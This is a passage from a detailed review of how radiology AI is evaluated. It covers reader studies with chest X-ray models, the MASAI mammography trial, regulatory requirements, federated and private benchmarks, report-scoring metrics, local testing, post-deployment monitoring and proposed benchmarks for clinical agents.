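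The own odds are the radiologist's opinion without the AI, and the likelihood ratio is the factor by which the AI's output should change those odds. An ideal radiologist would have b and d equal to 1 and use a likelihood ratio that counts only what the AI adds to what they have already seen. The radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight (b was 0.26 and d was 0.88) and treated its output as independent evidence, although both opinions came from the same X-ray.

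Suppose 20% of patients have an airspace opacity. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%. The model responds to the same shadow and also gives 40%. If its output adds no information, the radiologist should stay at 40%. But someone who had not seen the X-ray would use that output to go from 20% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A radiologist who applied this factor in full would go up to 64%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would still go up to 47% because of counting the same shadow twice.

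Giving the AI too little weight would not do harm by itself, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction, though not far enough. Double counting, however, can move an opinion in the wrong direction. A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' answers with the model's reached an AUC of 0.88, so the two together contained more information than the model alone, but the radiologists couldn't use the extra information.

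Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals would usually do better to let either the model or a radiologist decide a case alone than to have them work together. But their calculation treats one finding at a time. If a model rules out airspace opacity, a radiologist still has to check the X-ray for fractures and everything else, so the hospital would save less time than the calculation suggests.

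### Which radiologists benefit

An average effect of zero could mean that the model affected nobody, or that it helped some radiologists and hurt others. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined 140 radiologists from the same experiment and all 15 findings for which the model gave a prediction. It measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the experts', on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of AI ranged from increasing a radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4 points, while errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

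Radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI did not predict who would benefit from assistance. The size of the model's error mattered much more. When the model's probability was within 20 points of the experts', assistance reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, assistance increased their error by 17 points. Mistakes this large were rare, occurring in only 371 assessments, but the radiologists often failed to recognise them.

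Yu and colleagues also warn that a hospital that tries out AI on its weakest readers could overestimate the benefit. A radiologist who does unusually badly on some cases, partly by chance, will probably do better on them next time with or without AI. Weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more when the team measured skill and improvement on the same cases, but the pattern was no longer statistically significant when it used separate cases for each.

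*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists, using yes-or-no answers instead of distances between probabilities. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI, or about one more correct answer in every 190. Radiologists who were less accurate to begin with gained more, as did those whose average confidence was close to their actual accuracy. The second result is tentative because it could be due to chance under a more detailed measure of calibration.

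Other experiments have found larger benefits:

- In *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, 24 physicians raised their average AUC on chest X-rays from 0.773 to 0.874, and every one of them improved.
- In *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities*, 12 physicians read the same 230 X-rays twice, four weeks apart, and their average AUC was 0.861 without AI and 0.886 with it.
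- In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists scored higher with AI and took 41% less time. However, they all read the first 50 X-rays without AI and a different 50 with it, so practice or easier cases could explain some of the gain.

AI may still help people read X-rays, despite the negative result of Agarwal and colleagues. Their model dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities, without marking where the suspected abnormality was. Yu and colleagues think that showing the location might help radiologists judge whether to believe a prediction. But the experiment is strong evidence that a hospital can't infer a benefit from a model's accuracy, since this model was more accurate than most of the participants and still didn't help them.

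### A lung-clot detector in daily use

Experiments also can't show how habits change over years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracks the use of an FDA-cleared program for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A large academic health system introduced the program at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The study covers 117,063 CT scans and 389 radiologists.

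When the program detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologists' queue and displays an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious area. Other scans keep their place. Radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the program was usually right, or they may have stopped checking its results as carefully. Agreement rates can't separate these explanations, because the study has no independent reference for whether a clot was there.

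Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the program's positive results while others accepted nearly all of them. A program with a single leaderboard sensitivity can therefore affect two patients in the same hospital very differently, depending on who reads their scans.

The average time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours while the number of scans rose by 16%. For scans with a clot, however, the average time rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours, although the program was supposed to prioritize them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists spent longer reviewing these scans. But 24 minutes seems like a lot of extra review time, and busier departments might be another cause.

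They also report that the number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, and see this as a sign of higher productivity. But if the total rose by only 16%, about 40% fewer radiologists must have been reading such scans in a given month. The hospitals may have just given this work to fewer people. Ten scans a month is also a small part of a radiologist's job.

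Patients' death rates hardly changed after the program came into use. This is reassuring about safety but weak evidence of benefit, since many other things affect whether these patients live. Follow-up scans are also hard to interpret. Some patients diagnosed with a clot that the program had not detected were scanned again within 30 days. In 54% of those later scans, neither the radiologist nor the program found a clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

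### The DREAM challenge and MammoScreen

Breast screening is the clearest case of a challenge entry becoming a medical product. The Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge ran in 2016 and 2017 with 126 teams from 44 countries. Schaffter, Buist and colleagues published the results in 2020 in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*.

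The challenge avoided several weaknesses common in others. It checked predictions against whether a woman was diagnosed with cancer within 12 months of screening, which is a better reference than a panel's opinion of the image. Entrants submitted programs instead of downloading the main dataset. The organisers used 144,231 examinations of 85,580 US women for training and validation, then tested the programs on 166,578 examinations of 68,008 women in Sweden.

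To compare the best program with radiologists, the organisers set its threshold so that it found the same share of cancers as they did:

| | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Best program's AUC | 0.858 | 0.903 |
| Best program's specificity | 66.2% | 81.2% |
| Radiologists' specificity | 90.5% | 98.5% |

The program still performed well in a new country, but it did much worse than the radiologists in both countries. Used alone, it would have given a false alarm to 34% of US women without cancer, compared with 9.5% for radiologists. In Sweden, the figures were 19% and 1.5%.

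The organisers then used a formula to combine the leading programs' scores with the US radiologists' assessments. This raised the AUC to 0.942 and the specificity to 92.0%, so false alarms fell from 95 to 80 per 1,000 women without cancer. As in the chest X-ray experiment, this shows that the programs' output contained useful extra information, but not that radiologists who saw it would use that information.

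Reinke and colleagues note that Therapixel, the French company with the top-performing program, went on to develop MammoScreen, which the FDA has cleared. Before clearance, Therapixel needed more evidence, including a test of how radiologists performed with the software. Pacilè and colleagues reported in 2020 that 14 radiologists who read 240 mammograms had an average AUC of 0.769 without MammoScreen and 0.797 with it.

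This gain is modest, and the 240 examinations included a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees, which can change how readers behave. The readers' decisions also had no consequences for patients. The challenge was still useful because it identified a promising method on a large independent test and showed, by comparison with radiologists, that the method was not ready to replace them.

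### What the MASAI trial measured

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening itself. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women, who were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. According to Lund University, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram in the AI group, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

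The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These include cancers that the readers missed and cancers that grew quickly after the screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
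| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |

ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results in which radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and screening found 29% more cancers. Specificity was equal in both groups, with about 15 unnecessary recalls per 1,000 women without cancer in each.

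The researchers designed MASAI to check that AI did not make screening worse. They decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than normal. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the evidence by presenting the 12% as an established reduction, since chance could easily explain it. The lower counts of invasive and larger cancers are promising, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

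The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the 76 or so extra cancers would therefore not otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding some of them early may save lives, while others may grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Data from later screening rounds and on breast cancer deaths would help distinguish the two.

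No collection of old mammograms could have produced these results:

- **Cancers found.** As in the prostate studies, few people with a clear result have a biopsy, so an old dataset counts a cancer that only the program found as a false alarm. In the trial, radiologists could recall the woman and find out.
- **Recalls.** A program can flag an image, but in MASAI radiologists decided whom to recall after seeing what it had marked.
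- **Workload.** A dataset can show how many mammograms fall below a risk threshold, but not how radiologists would use the scores or how long they would take.
- **Interval cancers.** An old dataset may include them, but they occurred after ordinary screening. Only a study that uses the AI on patients can count the ones that still occur with it.

A Norwegian study described by Yao and Chae (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* applied a commercial program to 30,724 past examinations. It estimated that using the program to decide which examinations need a second reading could cut radiologists' reading by about 70%, but would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. This estimate from stored images is useful for deciding whether a trial is worthwhile, but it assumes that radiologists would make the same decisions when working with the program.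 They might read more carefully if they knew no colleague would check a scan, or less carefully if the program had rated it low-risk.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators assess a particular product for a stated use rather than ranking programs on a task, as a challenge does. In the United States, most imaging AI goes through the FDA's 510(k) process, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The evidence needed depends on how the product will be used. For a program that only moves urgent scans up the queue, the company can rely largely on measurements of the program's speed and its accuracy on stored scans. If radiologists will consult the program while making a diagnosis, the FDA generally expects a study that compares their performance with and without it.

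The FDA doesn't require a perfect reference standard, and Agarwal and colleagues note that it often accepts the judgment of an expert panel, much like CheXpert's. They also point out that most of the tools it allows for clinical decisions assist a doctor instead of working alone, so any claim of benefit depends heavily on how the tool affects the doctor.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation that weighs a product's benefits against its risks in its intended use. The manufacturer must also keep collecting evidence after the product goes on sale. The regulation does not always require a new randomised trial, so a product can be sold legally in Europe without a trial like MASAI.

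A good challenge can supply part of what both systems need. A hidden test set gives an independent estimate of accuracy, and a test at many hospitals, like FeTS, can reveal the scanners or patients on which a program fails. But the result applies only to the version the organisers tested, and companies often retrain or simplify their entries before selling them. A company also has to choose a threshold, write instructions for users and show that the test patients resemble the patients the program is intended for.

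Approval doesn't guarantee that a product will work well in a particular clinic. Google's eye-screening program already had European clearance, which Thailand recognised, when Thai nurses found that it rejected many of the photographs they took.

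## Evaluations that come closer to clinical use

The MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up, so few developers could repeat it for every product, let alone every new version. Several less demanding study designs give a hospital more information than a leaderboard does, but each fixes only some of a challenge's defects.

### Sending the program to the hospitals

Hospitals often need several months or more to agree on how to share patient data. Federated evaluation avoids much of this by sending the program to the hospitals, as the FeTS challenge did. FeTS ran on MedPerf, an open platform designed by the non-profit MLCommons. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe how a test proceeds:

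1. A committee, which may include doctors, regulators and patient groups, chooses a clinical problem. It decides which patients to include, how experts should label the scans and which metrics to use. It then registers three containers: one prepares data, one holds an example model and one calculates scores.
2. Each hospital runs the preparation container on its own scans, which puts them in a common format and checks for damaged files. The hospital labels the scans and registers the dataset, but the scans stay where they are.
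3. Developers pack their trained models into containers. Each model has to pass a compatibility test, and the committee has to approve it.
4. The hospital downloads the models, checks that they are safe and runs them on its own computers. The scoring container compares their output with the labels.
5. The hospital reviews the scores and, if it approves, uploads them to the MedPerf server, which combines the results from all hospitals.

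This design greatly increases the variety of patients and scanners in a test. It doesn't improve the reference answers, because each hospital labels its own scans and outsiders usually can't check the labels.

The last step also creates a risk, because a hospital sees its scores before it decides whether to upload them. Suppose a model has an average Dice score of 0.90 at nine hospitals and 0.60 at a tenth. The overall average is 0.87, but if the tenth hospital withholds its score, the reported average rises to 0.90. The committee could reduce this risk by publishing how many hospitals ran each model without uploading a score.

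Federated evaluation is also less private for models that run only on a company's servers, because the hospital has to send its scans there. Karargyris and colleagues suggest using online services that guarantee compliance with privacy law.

FeTS remains the main evidence that MedPerf works at scale. Two of the pilot studies, on brain tumours and the pancreas, used public datasets to represent hospitals, so they tested the software more than the models. Early users complained of sparse documentation and uninformative error logs, which matters because FeTS took several weeks to set up.

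*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* proposes running challenges in two phases. The first would use a smaller, less varied dataset, and the second would test programs at many hospitals to find out where they fail and why. If only ten programs advanced to the second phase, testing them on 100 patients would take about 21 hours of computing, compared with 86 hours for the 41 programs in FeTS.

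The first round could eliminate a program that would have done best elsewhere. For brain tumours this is probably a small loss, since the leading FeTS programs had similar scores at any one hospital. The hospitals would also have to keep the system running between rounds, despite changes in staff and equipment. Even a phase 2 challenge uses stored scans, so it can't show whether patients benefit.

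### A private test set from 67 sites

Organisers can also collect scans from many hospitals in one place and keep them private. ReXrank, a leaderboard for programs that write chest X-ray reports, does this with ReXGradient, a test set of 10,000 studies of 7,004 patients from 67 US sites (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, *ReXrank*, 2024). It also tests models on three public sets: 2,347 studies from MIMIC-CXR, 590 from IU X-ray, and 200 from CheXpert Plus, which adds written reports to CheXpert.

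The 2024 results cover 16 models. The table gives the ranks of four of them for writing the "findings" section, the detailed description of the image:

| Model | ReXGradient | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-ray | CheXpert Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| MAIRA-2 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| VLCI, trained on IU X-ray | 3 | 13 | 2 | 14 |
| CheXpertPlus, trained on CheXpert Plus and MIMIC-CXR | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

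A developer who reported results on only one of these datasets could seriously mislead readers. Models tended to do better on the datasets they had trained on, which is a good reason to use a private test. MedVersa ranked first on ReXGradient, which is impressive because it had learned to write reports from a different dataset, MIMIC-CXR.

ReXGradient's confidence intervals are narrow mostly because its test set is large, though Zhang and colleagues regard them as a sign that the benchmark is reliable. The test set has 50 times as many studies as CheXpert Plus, so the intervals should be about seven times narrower even if the data were no better.

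ReXrank's private test may be less independent than it was. In *ReXGradient-160K*, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) released 160,000 studies of 109,487 patients from 79 US sites and kept another 10,000 studies private for ReXrank. Developers can now train on scans from the same supplier as the test scans, and probably from many of the same sites. If a model was trained on these scans, a good score is weaker evidence that it will work at a new hospital.

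Models tested on the private set may also have trained on other X-rays of the same patients. *ReXVQA* (2025) reports 109,722 patients across all 170,000 studies, only 235 more than in the public part. If both counts are right, most patients in the private set also appear in the public data. But the counts may be inconsistent, since the two papers also give different numbers, three and four, for the health systems that supplied the scans. The organisers could settle this by stating whether they divided the data by patient.

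According to the 2024 paper, a lower-resolution version of the private data is available under licence, so the images may not be completely hidden. Two of the paper's authors founded Gradient Health, which supplied the images.

### Whether scoring whole reports is better

ReXrank's task is much closer to a radiologist's work than CheXpert's. The reports it scores can mention a fracture, a misplaced tube or anything else in the image, whereas only five findings counted towards a model's CheXpert rank. ReXrank also supplies clinical context, such as the reason for the X-ray, which some models can use.

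Scoring the reports is harder. BLEU-2, one of ReXrank's eight scores, counts the words and pairs of neighbouring words that a report shares with the radiologist's. If the radiologist wrote "no evidence of pneumothorax or pleural effusion", a program that leaves out "no" reverses the meaning but scores 0.85 out of 1. One that writes "the lungs are fully expanded with no fluid around them" is right but scores 0 because it shares no word pairs.

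Other scores try to measure the medical content:

- SembScore compares 14 labels that a program extracts from each report.
- RadGraph-F1 compares the findings and body parts mentioned, and how the report connects them.
- GREEN uses a language model to find clinically significant errors.
- FineRadScore uses a language model to correct the report line by line, rates each correction from 1 to 4 for severity, and keeps the highest rating.

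These scores sometimes rank different models first. ReXrank's default ranking uses RadCliQ, which combines BLEU, SembScore, RadGraph-F1 and another text score, and it ranks MedVersa first on ReXGradient. RadGraph-F1 and GREEN both rank VLCI first by a narrow margin. FineRadScore gives five models the same top score.

Scoring whole reports has some of the same limits as scoring single findings. SembScore reduces each report to a fixed list of labels. The reference is one radiologist's report, so a model can lose points for correctly mentioning an enlarged heart that the radiologist left out.

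Averages can still hide serious errors. A report with nine correct sentences and one missed pneumothorax closely resembles the reference report, although the omission may matter more than the nine correct sentences. FineRadScore handles this best in principle, because it counts only the worst error.

*RadEval* (2025), a framework for scoring radiology text, includes only reports with both a findings section and an impression, so its results may not apply to hospitals where radiologists often write only one of them.

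### Testing a product before buying it

A hospital can't learn from either design how a product will perform on its own patients. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) describes a small local test at Trillium Health Partners, a group of community hospitals in Ontario. Despite its name, the method is unrelated to public challenges. The hospitals were considering a commercial program that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, so that radiologists can read the abnormal ones first.

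The method has five steps:

1. Decide exactly how the hospital would use the program.
2. List the kinds of case in which a failure would be likely or dangerous.
3. Calculate how many images of each kind the test needs.
4. Collect the images and have a radiologist confirm the answers.
5. Run the program, calculate its scores, and have a radiologist look through its mistakes.

The number of images a hospital needs depends on the sensitivity it expects and the lowest it would accept. Suppose the developer reports 95% and the hospital wants to be confident that the true sensitivity is above 85%. According to Sanayei and colleagues' table, the hospital needs 68 abnormal images. The program passes if it misses no more than five. A program with a true sensitivity of 85% would pass less than 5% of the time, and one with 95% about 88% of the time.

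Raising the minimum from 85% to 90% increases the number of abnormal images needed from 68 to 203, because the test has to distinguish two figures that are closer together. A minimum of 70% requires 19. The team accepted this lower minimum for unusual findings, which are hard to collect.

By these calculations the hospitals needed at least 274 images. They collected 410, about 1% of the roughly 40,000 chest X-rays they take in a year. The commercial program did much worse than its developer had reported:

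| Images | Number | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | – | 95.9% | – |
| Recent X-rays, unselected | 250 | 75.2% | 66.8–82.4% |
| Critical findings | 40 | 52.5% | 36.1–68.5% |
| Unusual findings | 20 | 50.0% | 27.2–72.8% |
| Only one finding in the image | 20 | 50.0% | 27.2–72.8% |

The developer reported a sensitivity of 95.9%. In this test, sensitivity was 43 percentage points lower for critical findings and 46 points lower for unusual ones. The test was far too small to measure sensitivity for unusual findings precisely, but even the upper end of the confidence interval is well below 95.9%. Specificity on the unselected X-rays was 82.9%, compared with the reported 93.4%.

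The program is designed to detect ten kinds of abnormality, but the hospitals counted any abnormality, so part of the drop may come from findings outside those ten. Even so, patients with those findings would still have their X-rays sent to the back of the queue. The program and three models trained on public data all missed an obvious pneumomediastinum (air in the central chest), which can be a surgical emergency.

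The team also checked for the chest drain shortcut, using 20 pneumothoraces with a drain and 20 without. The commercial program found 60% in each group. The model trained on CheXpert found 75% of those with a drain and 65% of those without, a difference of two patients that could easily be due to chance.

Collecting the images takes modest effort. Sanayei and colleagues estimate that radiologists at their hospitals could collect over 80% of them in six months by flagging suitable cases as they work, and 96% in a year. The last few rare cases would take up to three years. The 1% figure is the rate at which cases accumulate at those hospitals and should not be used to set the size of the test. A hospital with 10,000 X-rays a year needs as many images as a large one to reach the same certainty, so it has to collect for longer.

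Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence*, advise keeping the natural proportion of disease cases when testing how software will work in practice. The unselected X-rays keep that proportion, but the added edge cases don't, so a hospital should report results for the two groups separately. Except for some poor-quality images, all the edge cases were abnormal, so they can't show how often the program raises false alarms on difficult normal X-rays.

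### Comparing commercial products on the same scans

A hospital that tests one product doesn't know whether another would have done better. According to Sourlos and colleagues, there were more than 200 commercial AI products for radiology in early 2023, far too many for each hospital to test. Project AIR in the Netherlands compares products on scans their developers haven't seen. Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues published results in the journal *Radiology* in 2024, based on X-rays from seven Dutch hospitals.

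One study tested seven products that look for lung nodules (small round spots that may be cancer) on chest X-rays of 386 patients. A chest radiologist set the reference answers using CT scans, which are a much better reference than a panel's opinion of the same X-ray. Human readers had an average AUC of 0.81 on a subset of the images. Four of the products did significantly better, with AUCs from 0.86 to 0.93.

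The project also tested two products that estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. Their typical errors were about 0.6 years, similar to those of human readers.

This evaluation is more useful to a buyer than a challenge ranking because it covers products that are on sale. But only nine of the 17 eligible products took part. Companies that expect a poor result have a reason to stay out, so the missing products may be worse on average. Buyers could encourage participation by refusing to consider products without an independent result.

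The comparison also tested the products alone, so it can't show how radiologists would perform with them. Organisers need new hidden scans and new CT-based answers to keep the comparison current.

### Monitoring a program in use

A program can pass every test and get worse later, for example when a hospital replaces a scanner or the company updates the software. Even without knowing the right answers, the hospital can track how many scans the program rejects, how long it takes, what share it flags, and whether slice thickness or patients' ages have changed.

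Large changes show up quickly in these figures. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week, 20 of which show a pneumothorax. A program with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag about 67 a week, with chance variation of about 8 in either direction. If a new scanner lowers the program's scores and the program flags only 33, the hospital should notice within a week.

A fall in sensitivity alone is much harder to see. If it drops from 90% to 70%, the program misses 6 pneumothoraces a week instead of 2, but the number of flags only falls from 67 to 63. It would take about 35 weeks of data to clearly distinguish that drop in the average from chance.

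The hospital can find this problem much sooner by comparing the program's output with radiologists' reports. A language model can search the reports for cases of pneumothorax, and staff can check which ones the program failed to flag. A rise from 2 to 6 missed cases a week would probably be noticeable within a week or two.

But the reports aren't independent of the program if radiologists see its output before writing them, as they did with the lung-clot detector. One remedy is to have radiologists read a random sample of scans without the output. This is expensive for rare diseases because the sample has to be large. In the example, 100 X-rays that the program didn't flag would contain only 0.2 missed pneumothoraces on average before the program got worse.

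Some reference answers are not available for years. In breast screening, for example, interval cancers may take two years to appear. At the MASAI rate of 1.55 per 1,000, a clinic that screens 20,000 women a year would expect 31 interval cancers from each year's screening. A 20% increase would add about 6, which is roughly the ordinary variation due to chance, so clinics would have to pool their results to detect it reliably.

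In some cases, the correct diagnosis is never known. For example, monitoring cannot count a tumour that both the program and the radiologist miss and that never causes symptoms.

A hospital can also rerun a stored test set whenever the company changes the software. This detects a bad update at once, but not a change in scanners or patients. Sanayei and colleagues suggest using the failures found before purchase as targets for monitoring, so their hospitals might watch how each new version handles pneumomediastinum.

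### What the 2026 proposals ask for

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks* that a new benchmark should measure something older ones don't, have full documentation of its data and scoring, and test whether a model is ready for clinical use. Their recommendations include sets of rare and dangerous cases, minimum scores for severe conditions, results for each patient group, and repeated testing as medical practice changes. They also want benchmarks to test calibration and measure how well and how quickly radiologists work with the software.

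They recommend scoring report-writing programs on factual correctness and on how many of the findings each report covers. They also warn that a general model may have been trained on public test data, so organisers should record when they released each dataset and check for contamination.

Researchers have tried many of these ideas separately. FeTS tested programs at new hospitals, BraTS once had a task on uncertainty, and Agarwal and colleagues tested how radiologists performed with help from a CheXpert model. Combining them all in one benchmark is still only a recommendation, and few organisers could afford it.

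Demographic parity, one of the recommended measures, needs care because it requires a model to flag the same share of patients in every group. If 10% of older patients and 2% of younger ones have a disease, a model that diagnoses every patient correctly fails this test. Equalised odds, which Lin and colleagues also mention, is more suitable because it compares sensitivity and false-alarm rates between groups.

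The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) has begun to build benchmarks of this kind. RSNA's webinar *Benchmarking AI in Radiology* (2026) describes the society's working group and an early chest X-ray benchmark. The first benchmark on RSNA's website covers conditions such as appendicitis on emergency abdominal CT scans, and uses answers that several readers agreed on. The site lists a multi-centre chest X-ray benchmark as still being planned.

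Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, address systems that carry out a series of steps, such as asking about symptoms, ordering tests and suggesting treatment. They propose judging three things:

- **Appropriate actions.** Does the agent take sensible steps at the right time?
- **Safety.** Does it check for warning signs, and for reasons a treatment could be dangerous?
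- **Use of resources.** Does it avoid unnecessary tests, referrals and costs?

Suppose two agents both diagnose appendicitis, one by asking about the pain and ordering a blood test and then an ultrasound scan, the other by ordering every available scan at once. A benchmark that checks only the diagnosis gives them the same score, although the second agent has exposed the patient to needless radiation and delay. An evaluation that also scored the choice of tests would measure whether an agent can judge if a patient needs a scan at all. BraTS, CheXpert and fastMRI can't measure this because they use data from patients who have already been scanned.

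Doctors can reasonably take different routes to a diagnosis, so Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want expert panels to define a range of acceptable routes, which they expect to be expensive. Real patient records also contain results only for the tests that doctors ordered. If an agent requests a different scan, the benchmark has to return a made-up result or refuse the request, and either could affect what the agent does next.

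*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) presents an early benchmark for agents that use tools. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* describes another, MedAgentBench, which sets 300 tasks in a simulated record system built from Stanford data. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026), which Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite, found that giving models extra tools brought only modest gains and used far more resources. Scoring an agent's whole sequence of steps against a range of acceptable practice is still mostly a proposal.

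The table compares the designs on the six conditions for inferring a benefit to patients from a score.

| Design | Right task | Sound reference | Useful metric | Reliable comparison | Other hospitals | Benefit in use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated evaluation | No change | No change | No change | Better, with more patients | Yes | No | Tried at 32 institutions |
| Private test set (ReXrank) | Closer | No | Partly | Better, with more patients | Partly, US only | No | In use |
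| Local test before purchase | Yes | Partly | Yes, for critical findings | Weak for small groups | Yes, for one hospital | No | Tried at one hospital group |
| Product comparison (Project AIR) | Partly | Yes, for lung nodules | No change | Partly, some companies absent | Yes, Dutch hospitals | No | Tried |
| Monitoring | Yes | Partly, some answers never arrive | Depends on what staff track | No | Yes, for one hospital | Partly | Tried in part |
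| Lin and colleagues' benchmark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Recommended |
| Agent benchmark | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No | Early versions only |
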